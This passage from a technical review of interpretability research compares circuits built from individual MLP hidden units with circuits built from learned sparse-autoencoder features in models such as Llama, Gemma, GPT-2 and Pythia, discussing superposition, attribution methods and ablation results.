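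Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 hidden units for "The secretaries near the cars", which illustrates those earlier steps. At the subject noun and the preposition after it, the units with the highest scores were mostly in the middle layers and detected the noun's number. One unit in layer 17, which responds to plural nouns in several languages, scored 0.112 at the subject. At the last noun, just before the verb, the highest scores, up to 0.516, came from units in layers 29 to 31, many of which respond to verb forms or pronouns.

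A unit in layer 19 that responds to plural subjects was among the top units at the subject, the preposition and the last noun, so it counts as three nodes. A circuit can therefore have fewer distinct hidden units than nodes.

### Testing the explanation

Arora and colleagues tentatively attribute the smaller circuits at $h$ to its privileged basis. But in Llama, $h$ also has 3.5 times as many coordinates as $m$, and the extra nodes might explain the result.

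Cutting the same effect into 3.5 times as many equal pieces makes the circuit larger, so extra nodes could only help by offering a better choice of directions. An SAE offers this by having far more features than its vector has coordinates, which lets it use a separate feature for each property. The results with IG are compatible with this idea, since circuits got smaller as the number of candidates per layer rose from 4,096 at $m$ to 14,336 at $h$ and 32,768 for the SAEs.

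In experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Arora and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and found no significant difference in circuit size. If four times as many learned features make no significant difference, having 3.5 times as many coordinates seems unlikely to reduce a circuit by a factor of 100.

A more direct test would be to multiply $h$ by a random rotation and build circuits from the rotated coordinates. There would still be 14,336 coordinates, but they would no longer line up with the hidden units. If the privileged basis explains the small circuits, the rotated circuits should be much larger. Arora and colleagues don't report this test, so that explanation remains a well-supported hypothesis.

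#### The templates

All four tasks test one grammatical choice in sentences with a fixed pattern. An ablated unit takes its average value over such sentences, so it still carries whatever they have in common, for example that a verb should come next. The circuit only has to supply information about grammatical number. This makes small circuits possible, so they don't show that Llama's grammar depends on about 200 hidden units.

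The shared pattern probably doesn't explain the difference between $h$ and $m$, because both reading points benefit from it. Circuits at $h$ were still the smallest under zero ablation, which also removes the shared information. The templates do limit how far the result generalises. A behaviour that relies on many more units, such as recalling facts about a wide range of topics, could have a different ratio.

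#### The SAE error terms

The error term is the difference between a vector and its imperfect SAE reconstruction. Arora and colleagues let it enter a circuit as a single node if its score is high enough. In Llama, each error node has 4,096 coordinates, so it can hold far more information than one hidden unit.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes can't be compared fairly with neurons. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance on agreement, while removing those for the attention and block outputs did less harm. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an Alignment Forum post on a similar circuit in Gemma-2-2B, reports that ablating the residual stream's error nodes destroyed performance completely, but that restoring a narrow group of SAE features in the later middle layers repaired all of the damage. The error nodes may therefore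 carry intermediate results that other features can replace.

Counting an error term as one node makes SAE circuits look smaller than they are, which strengthens the claim that hidden units do about as well as SAE features. It doesn't affect the comparison between $h$ and $m$, since neither has error terms.

One finding also favours SAEs. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method that learns which SAE features to keep instead of taking those with the highest IG scores. On tasks including subject-verb agreement, the method found smaller circuits that explained the behaviour better. SAE circuits chosen by attribution scores may therefore be larger than necessary, and so may circuits of hidden units.

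#### The points that Arora and colleagues did not compare

Arora and colleagues compared $h$ with the block output, the attention output and the residual stream. They didn't test the gate value $g$ or the up value $u$. They also didn't test the pre-activation $z$ in a plain block, since Llama and Gemma both have gated blocks. The values $g$, $u$ and $z$ are all outputs of linear projections with fixed coordinates, so we can't infer from the result at $m$ how they would perform.

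RelP with the half rule and a zero baseline would select the same units whether attributions are read at $g$, $u$ or $h$. The circuits could still differ in faithfulness, because mean-ablating only the gate values of units outside the circuit would let their up values keep passing information to the rest of the model.

### Learning which units to keep

If a circuit at $m$ is large partly because attribution scores rank its coordinates badly, a method without attribution scores might give a different answer. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, train a mask that decides which parts of a model to keep. They run the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one, for instance with the names swapped, and give every node a mask value $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The node's value becomes

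$$s_i\,v_i^{\text{clean}} + (1 - s_i)\,v_i^{\text{corrupted}}.$$

Training adjusts all the mask values together. It rewards the masked model for giving the right answer and for matching the full model's predictions, and it penalises every node that stays. At the end, each mask value becomes either 0 or 1, so a pruned node takes its value entirely from the corrupted input.

Haider and colleagues use masks for whole blocks, attention heads and individual coordinates. Each feed-forward block has two sets of coordinate masks, M1 for the first linear layer and M2 for the second. In GPT-2, M1 has 3,072 entries per layer and M2 has 768, so M1 masks the wide vector between the projections and M2 masks the block output $m$. Haider and colleagues also label M1 as keys and M2 as values, but a coordinate of $m$ is not a value vector in the sense of the key-value view.

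Haider and colleagues don't specify whether M1 comes before or after the nonlinearity. Its placement doesn't affect the final circuit in GPT-2, because patching gives the same result at $z$ and $h$. The placement could matter during training, when mask values lie between 0 and 1. It could matter more in Llama, where the first linear layer might be the gate projection, the up projection or both.

The table shows how many coordinates of each vector remained. In the names task, the model again identifies who receives something in a sentence with two names. In the pronouns task, it chooses "he" or "she" to match a name, and in the years task, it completes a later year. The counts are totals across layers, and the percentages are shares of all the coordinates in the model.

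| Model | Task | Wide vector (M1) kept | Block output (M2) kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | names | 26.4% (9,735) | 40.1% (3,699) |
| GPT-2 | pronouns | 8.9% (3,291) | 13.7% (1,261) |
| GPT-2 | years | 9.1% (3,366) | 16.3% (1,506) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | names | 17.7% (23,193) | 23.5% (7,700) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | pronouns | 19.3% (25,320) | 26.0% (8,528) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | names | 20.4% (93,803) | 34.9% (45,807) |
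| Llama 3.1 8B | pronouns | 19.1% (87,728) | 27.5% (36,004) |

In every case, the circuits kept a smaller share of the wide activation vector than of the block output. Haider and colleagues conclude that the activation vector is easier to compress. The GPT-2 circuits still gave the right answer 96% to 99% of the time.

Much of this pruning removes whole blocks, which deletes both vectors at once, so the difference is clearer in the blocks that remain. In GPT-2's circuit for names, the six remaining blocks keep 53% of the wide vector and 80% of the output coordinates. The gap is largest in GPT-2 XL on the years task, where the remaining blocks keep 48% of the wide vector and 97% of the output coordinates. We would expect this if each hidden unit's value vector spreads over nearly all the output coordinates, because removing half of the units would still leave almost every coordinate in use.

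The counts show the opposite. In every row of the table, more hidden units survive than output coordinates, usually two to three times as many. Arora and colleagues found 100 times fewer nodes at $h$.

The training objective may explain part of this. Haider and colleagues scale the penalty separately for each type of node, so that removing 1% of the hidden units should reduce it by about as much as removing 1% of the block output. In GPT-2, the penalty for keeping a hidden unit is therefore only a quarter of that for keeping an output coordinate. Because the objective doesn't specifically minimise the number of hidden units, comparing the percentage of each type kept is fairer than comparing counts.

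The masks also depend on each other, because once M1 has removed a hidden unit's effect, M2 doesn't need to remove it. The results therefore don't show how small a circuit would be with masks on only one of the two vectors, which a direct comparison would require.

Even the shares differ by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2, far less than the factor of 100 that Arora and colleagues found. They needed about 200 nodes for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, while the mask for the names task keeps nearly 94,000 hidden units in a model of the same size. Besides using a different task, Haider and colleagues require the circuit to match the full model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, rather than one difference between two verbs. They also fill the pruned nodes with values that favour a wrong answer, and prune attention at the same time. When we compare shares, their experiment supports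 the direction of Arora and colleagues' result, but it can't confirm the factor of 100.

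## Whether single hidden units are the right units at all

The same hidden units get different scores depending on whether attributions are read at the pre-activation $z$ or the hidden activation $h$. Some researchers doubt that single units are worth scoring at all. If each unit encodes several unrelated features, a researcher could score a unit correctly and still not know what it represents.

### More features than units

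The usual argument against single units is the superposition hypothesis, which *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains as a trade-off. A model can predict text better if it represents more features, but a layer with $n$ units has only $n$ perpendicular directions. It can represent more features if their directions overlap, but this causes interference, because an active feature then looks a little like the features it overlaps with. Interference does little harm if each feature is rare, since two overlapping features seldom occur together.

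Four units are enough for a small example. Suppose each feature activates two of the units, so that the six possible pairs can represent six features. Units 1 and 2 together represent a plural subject, units 1 and 3 French text, and units 1 and 4 a quotation. A later layer can detect the plural subject by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1).$$

If only the plural subject is present, $h = (1, 1, 0, 0)$ and the detector for units 1 and 2 outputs 1. The detectors for the other five pairs output 0, because at most one of their units is active. But if the feature for units 3 and 4 is also present, all four units are active and all six detectors output 1, four of them wrongly.

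Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units per block, which form about 103 million pairs. Interference would prevent a model from using most of these pairs, but a block could clearly still represent more features than it has units.

In the example, gradient times activation gives units 1 and 2 a score of 1 each for the plural-subject detector. These scores correctly identify the units that mattered on that input. But labeling unit 1 "plural subject" would be a mistake, since it's just as active on French text and quotations. Reading at $z$ wouldn't help, because the same three features raise unit 1's pre-activation.

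If there are more features than coordinates, no rotation can give every feature its own coordinate. Elhage and colleagues accept that the privileged basis at $h$ makes features more likely to line up with units, and that especially important features might get units of their own, but they argue that the benefit of representing extra features can outweigh this tendency.

### Changing the nonlinearity

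Elhage and colleagues tried to reduce superposition by designing a nonlinearity that discourages it. GELU is roughly $x\,\sigma(1.7x)$. They replaced the logistic function $\sigma$ with a softmax over the whole layer and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x).$$

Large values suppress smaller ones, so $(4, 1, 4, 1)$ becomes about $(2, 0, 2, 0)$. A feature on a single unit, such as $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four units shrinks from $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ to $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$.

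SoLU seemed to make units easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored their performance. In blinded tests of the final design, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of the units, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that the extra normalisation also brought back some superposition. It rescales the whole vector, so it can enlarge a spread-out feature that SoLU had just made small. They read the units before this step, where such features are hard to see. More of the layer's information may therefore be hard to interpret than the remaining 40% of units would suggest.

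"Softmax Linear Units" calls its results moderate evidence for superposition. If models rely on superposition, a model that can no longer overlap its features should perform worse, as the first SoLU models did. But the researchers had added the normalisation to help with training, so part of the penalty may have come from ordinary training problems.

With ReLU, GELU and SiLU, patching a single unit at its pre-activation $z$ gives the same result as patching it at its activation $h$. This would not hold with SoLU, because its softmax combines all the units in a layer, so patching one unit's pre-activation also changes the other units' activations.

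### Learned features and groups of units

Most researchers who accept superposition keep the ordinary nonlinearity and look for the features afterwards. An SAE reads a vector $x$ from the model and computes

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU and $f$ has more entries than $x$. A second matrix turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$, and training favours solutions in which few entries of $f$ are active. In the four-unit example, an SAE trained on $h$ could learn six features, one for each pair.

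Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, build features directly from hidden units. They record the hidden activations of one block on $n$ tokens, put them in a matrix $A$ with one column per token, and look for two smaller matrices such that

$$A \approx ZY.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, defined as a weighted group of hidden units. Each column of $Y$ gives the amount of each feature on one token. The entries of $Y$ can't be negative, so features can only add to one another, although the weights in $Z$ can have either sign. The method keeps the groups small by setting all but the largest weights in each column of $Z$ to zero.

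| Method | What it reads | What it reconstructs | What a feature is |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | a vector such as $h$, $m$ or the residual stream | the same vector | a learned direction |
| Transcoder | the block's input | the block output $m$ | a learned unit with its own input and output weights |
| Factorisation | the hidden activations $h$ on many tokens | the same activations | a weighted group of hidden units |

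The output projection maps a group of hidden units, represented by the feature $z_i$ (a column of $Z$, not a pre-activation), to the vector $W_{\text{out}}z_i$ in the residual stream. Shafran and colleagues tested whether adding such a vector steers a model towards the feature's concept. They prompted the model with "I think that", amplified one feature at seven strengths in both directions, and sampled eight continuations for each setting. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept.

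In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, the factorised features did better than SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a supervised method that was given examples of the concept. The comparison kept each feature's best setting. Shafran and colleagues say that better tuning might have improved the small SAEs they trained themselves.

An experiment on GPT-2 Large suggests why one unit may belong to several features. The features for the seven days of the week shared a core of hidden units, and each also had units of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the units exclusive to Tuesday raised the logit of "Tuesday" by 0.5 and lowered those of the other days by 2.2 to 3.3. A core unit responds to all seven days, which are related, unlike the plural subjects and French text in the four-unit example.

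Shafran and colleagues' results support the idea that concepts belong to groups of units. But the study tested fewer than 500 features per block, and a Llama block has 14,336 hidden units, so it doesn't show that a block holds more features than units, which is the central claim of superposition.

### The cost of learned features

Circuits of SAE features often need error terms to work, because learned features only approximate the model. Hidden units are part of the model itself, so they need no error terms. Arora and colleagues also point out that studying a model through training would take extra computation with dictionaries, while its hidden units are available at every step.

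They recommend trying hidden units first, until researchers know more about the true features. They suggest Shafran and colleagues' factorisation as a compatible alternative without reconstruction error, but $ZY$ only approximates $A$. The groups can still be useful, since a researcher can go back to the recorded activations of the units in a group.

The two sides also disagree about feature splitting, where one feature in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. Arora and colleagues consider it a defect of learned features. Shafran and colleagues think it may reflect how the model builds specific concepts out of general ones. When they factorised their features for days of the week again into fewer features, those for single days merged into groups such as the weekend, and then into a general feature for days.

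On subject-verb agreement, circuits of hidden units can be about as small as circuits of SAE features. This is the strongest reply to the argument from superposition, but small circuits are compatible with superposition. In the four-unit example, a circuit for plural subjects needs two hidden units or one SAE feature. Judged by size, the two units are nearly as good as the one feature, even though each unit takes part in three unrelated features.

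### Three separate claims

Papers that defend hidden units can be making any of three claims:

- **Few units suffice.** A small set of units preserves the behaviour when a researcher ablates the rest.
- **Each unit has one meaning.** A single description covers everything that activates the unit.
- **Each unit has its own effect.** Changing that unit alone changes the output measurably.

The claims about size and effect hold in the four-unit example, but the claim about meaning does not. Removing either unit 1 or unit 2 changes the detector's output from 1 to 0, although each unit has several meanings.

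A few units can also be enough to preserve the output even when removing any one of them has no effect, as happens with backup mechanisms. For example, if a later layer takes the larger of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and both equal 1, either unit alone preserves the output, so removing just one changes nothing.

### Eighteen units for subject-verb agreement

Apart from Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits, the best evidence that few units suffice comes from Pythia-1B, a language model with 8,192 hidden units in each of its plain GELU blocks. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how the model predicts the verb after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". They used RelP to score the hidden activations on 400 sentence pairs and tested the circuit on 192 new pairs.

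Their measure $G$ is the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. Let $G_{\text{avg}}$ be its value after mean-ablating the circuit, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ its value after patching in the circuit's activations from the sentence with the opposite subject number. If $G'$ is the value when the whole model runs on that other sentence, with the two verbs kept in the same order, then

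$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G'}.$$

The final circuit contains 18 hidden units and one attention head. Ablating it reduced $G$ from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping its activations changed $G$ to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for the other sentence, a sufficiency of 83%. Yao and colleagues compared this circuit with the head plus all the hidden units in the same layers and token positions, about 115,000 in total. This much larger set had a necessity of only 83% and a sufficiency of only 88%.

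Much of the effect comes from the attention head, though, which on its own has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. A separate test without the head gives a better idea of how many units are needed. In that test, about 31 hidden units at the subject were enough to exceed 50% on both measures. Early in training, when the model already chose the right verb about as often, reaching that level took about 555 units. In eight normal training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, the final number ranged from 6 to 58, so it varies a lot even between models of the same design.

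Yao and colleagues chose the 18 units partly by hand. They started from 21 candidates, some found by RelP and some by another method, and removed three that made little difference. To check that RelP hadn't biased the selection, they also scored the units by integrated gradients (IG), using eight steps starting from each unit's value on the contrasting sentence. The top 50 units under RelP and IG had 44 in common, and all 18 circuit units were in the top 35 under both methods.

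That agreement may not extend far down the ranking. Yao and colleagues also compared their version of RelP, which counts only paths that bypass other feed-forward blocks, with one that includes all paths. The two versions shared 42 of their top 50 units but only 356 of their top 1,024. The strongest units seem easy to find, but which units belong to a larger circuit depends on the details of the method.

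The ten units at the subject respond to plural nouns. Yao and colleagues measured them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words. One unit in layer 9 had an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on the other words. The result is clear, but each test was a single word after "The", so a unit that also responds to certain phrases or to text in another language would pass too.

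The circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. Its sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", perhaps because the units that determine the verb form are tuned to follow a noun.

### What the units mean

Arora and colleagues' study of state capitals is more informative about meaning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to find the state and then its capital. For the Dallas question, RelP found 257 hidden units with high scores. The researchers then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

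These groups match the steps that earlier researchers found when they used cross-layer transcoders to study a different model. Scaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

Arora and colleagues also tested unit L23/N8079-, the highest-scoring unit in the "say a capital" group, on all 50 questions. By multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2, they could make the state replace the capital as the model's top answer on most of the questions. This is strong evidence that a single unit can have its own effect, and that the effect can be consistent across many prompts. It is weaker evidence about typical units, since they chose this one for its high score.

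The study is weaker evidence that each unit has one meaning. The researchers kept fewer than a tenth of the 257 units, and chose them because their descriptions made sense. Even some of those descriptions don't match the group's name. One of the two "Dallas" units responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" units responds to words ending in "un". These units may well help the model answer "Austin", but their roles on this prompt are narrower than what activates them elsewhere, or different from it.

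#### Describing groups instead of units

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping, partly because a circuit of hundreds of units is too large for a person to read. ADAG, their software, describes what each unit does on a prompt by two lists of numbers. One gives the contribution of each input token to the unit's activation, and the other gives the unit's contribution to each likely output:

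$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = h\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial h},$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $y_j$ is the logit of output $j$.

ADAG groups units that are similar on both lists. It computes a similarity for each list, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean. If two units have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two units that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions get a combined similarity of 0. Arora and colleagues say they often see such pairs.

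A language model then writes descriptions of each group. A second model reads each description and predicts the group's numbers on each prompt. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. The table compares descriptions by a human expert with the best of 20 by a language model, for eight groups that the researchers assembled by hand.

| Group | Inputs: human | Inputs: model | Outputs: human | Outputs: model |
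|---|---|---|---|---|
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| **Mean** | **0.78** | **0.77** | **0.65** | **0.81** |

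The model's descriptions are about as good as the expert's for inputs and better for outputs. The model's advantage may be partly an artefact of having 20 attempts and being scored by another language model. More importantly, the scores apply to groups of units on questions about state capitals. A group can have a clear role on these questions even if every unit in it does other things in other kinds of text.

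ADAG also automatically sorted the units for the whole set of questions into 64 groups. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing the group that promotes capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, and zeroing a group for Dallas and Texas reduced "Austin" to 52.7%. Zeroing most of the other groups had little effect, either because their roles are minor or because other units can replace them. In both cases, a high attribution score would overstate the effect of removing the group.

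### Effects that don't add up

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, challenges the claim that single units have their own effects. Mishra ablates hidden units in small models that reason in writing before they answer, and measures how much the loss rises on the reasoning text for grade-school maths problems. The results on units come from one model family, which includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 250,880 hidden units.

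Ablating one unit changed the loss by a median of 0.000024. A change to the model no larger than rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001, so the typical effect of a unit was too small to measure. Mishra also split the problems into two halves, measured the effects on each half, and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that both halves ranked the groups identically.

| Units ablated together | Correlation between the two halves |
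|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 for larger groups. Mishra concludes that researchers should measure importance in groups of at least about 100 units.

In another test, Mishra took 50 groups of 100 units and compared the effect of ablating all the units in a group at once with the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately. Ablating them at once raised the loss in 45 groups, whereas the separate effects summed to a decrease in all 50. Mishra attributes this to the effects of single units cancelling.

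The joint effect was typically only about a tenth as large as the sum of the single-unit effects, and usually had the opposite sign. Cancellation between units that raise the loss and units that lower it can't alone explain this difference, because it would affect the sum and the joint ablation equally. So either the effect of removing one unit must depend on which others are present, or the single-unit measurements must share an error. An error of −0.00001 in each measurement would be far below the noise level but would add up to −0.001 over 100 units. All 50 sums were negative, which makes such an error plausible but doesn't rule out interactions between units.

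The ranking test doesn't have this problem, because adding the same number to every effect doesn't change the ranking. It supports the narrower conclusion that Mishra's measurements can't rank most single units reliably.

Single-unit scores still had some value in Mishra's experiments. Ablating the 1% of units with the highest estimated importance raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups, including larger ones, raised it by at most 0.085. The estimates, which came from attribution patching, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true ablation effects. Mishra considered this too low to report results on single units. But that correlation would be unlikely if every single-unit effect were noise, so the strongest units probably have measurable effects.

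### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Mishra's result describes the median unit, while Arora et al. and Yao et al. tested units that already had high scores. A model can have a few units with large effects among hundreds of thousands with almost no effect.

The measures also differ in how much they dilute an effect. Yao and colleagues looked at a single choice between two verbs. Mishra averaged the loss over long passages of reasoning, where a given unit may matter at only a few tokens. If removing a unit raises the loss by 0.01 at one token in 500 and has no effect elsewhere, the average rises by 0.00002, which is about the size of Mishra's median effect. The same unit could be easy to detect in a test that measured the loss at that token alone.

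A minimum of 100 units can't be a general rule. Arora and colleagues zeroed a group of 13 units that ADAG had found, using a prompt that sometimes gets harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Harmful answers rose from 28% to 88%, although incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%. L23/N8079- and some of the Pythia units had clear effects on their own.

Opposing effects also occur in small circuits. Five of the 18 Pythia units work against the correct verb. Ablating one of them increased $G$ by between 2.7% and 7.0%, and ablating all five together increased it by 24.7%. The five separate increases must sum to between 17.8% and 30.7%, so the combined increase is consistent with simple addition. Yao and colleagues kept these units in the circuit because they wanted it to represent the model's mechanism, including the parts that reduce its performance.

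If unit effects don't add, ranking units separately and keeping the top $k$ can miss redundant units and count a joint effect more than once. Running Mishra's comparison of single and joint ablations on the agreement and capitals circuits would be a useful check, because many single-unit effects there should be large enough to measure.
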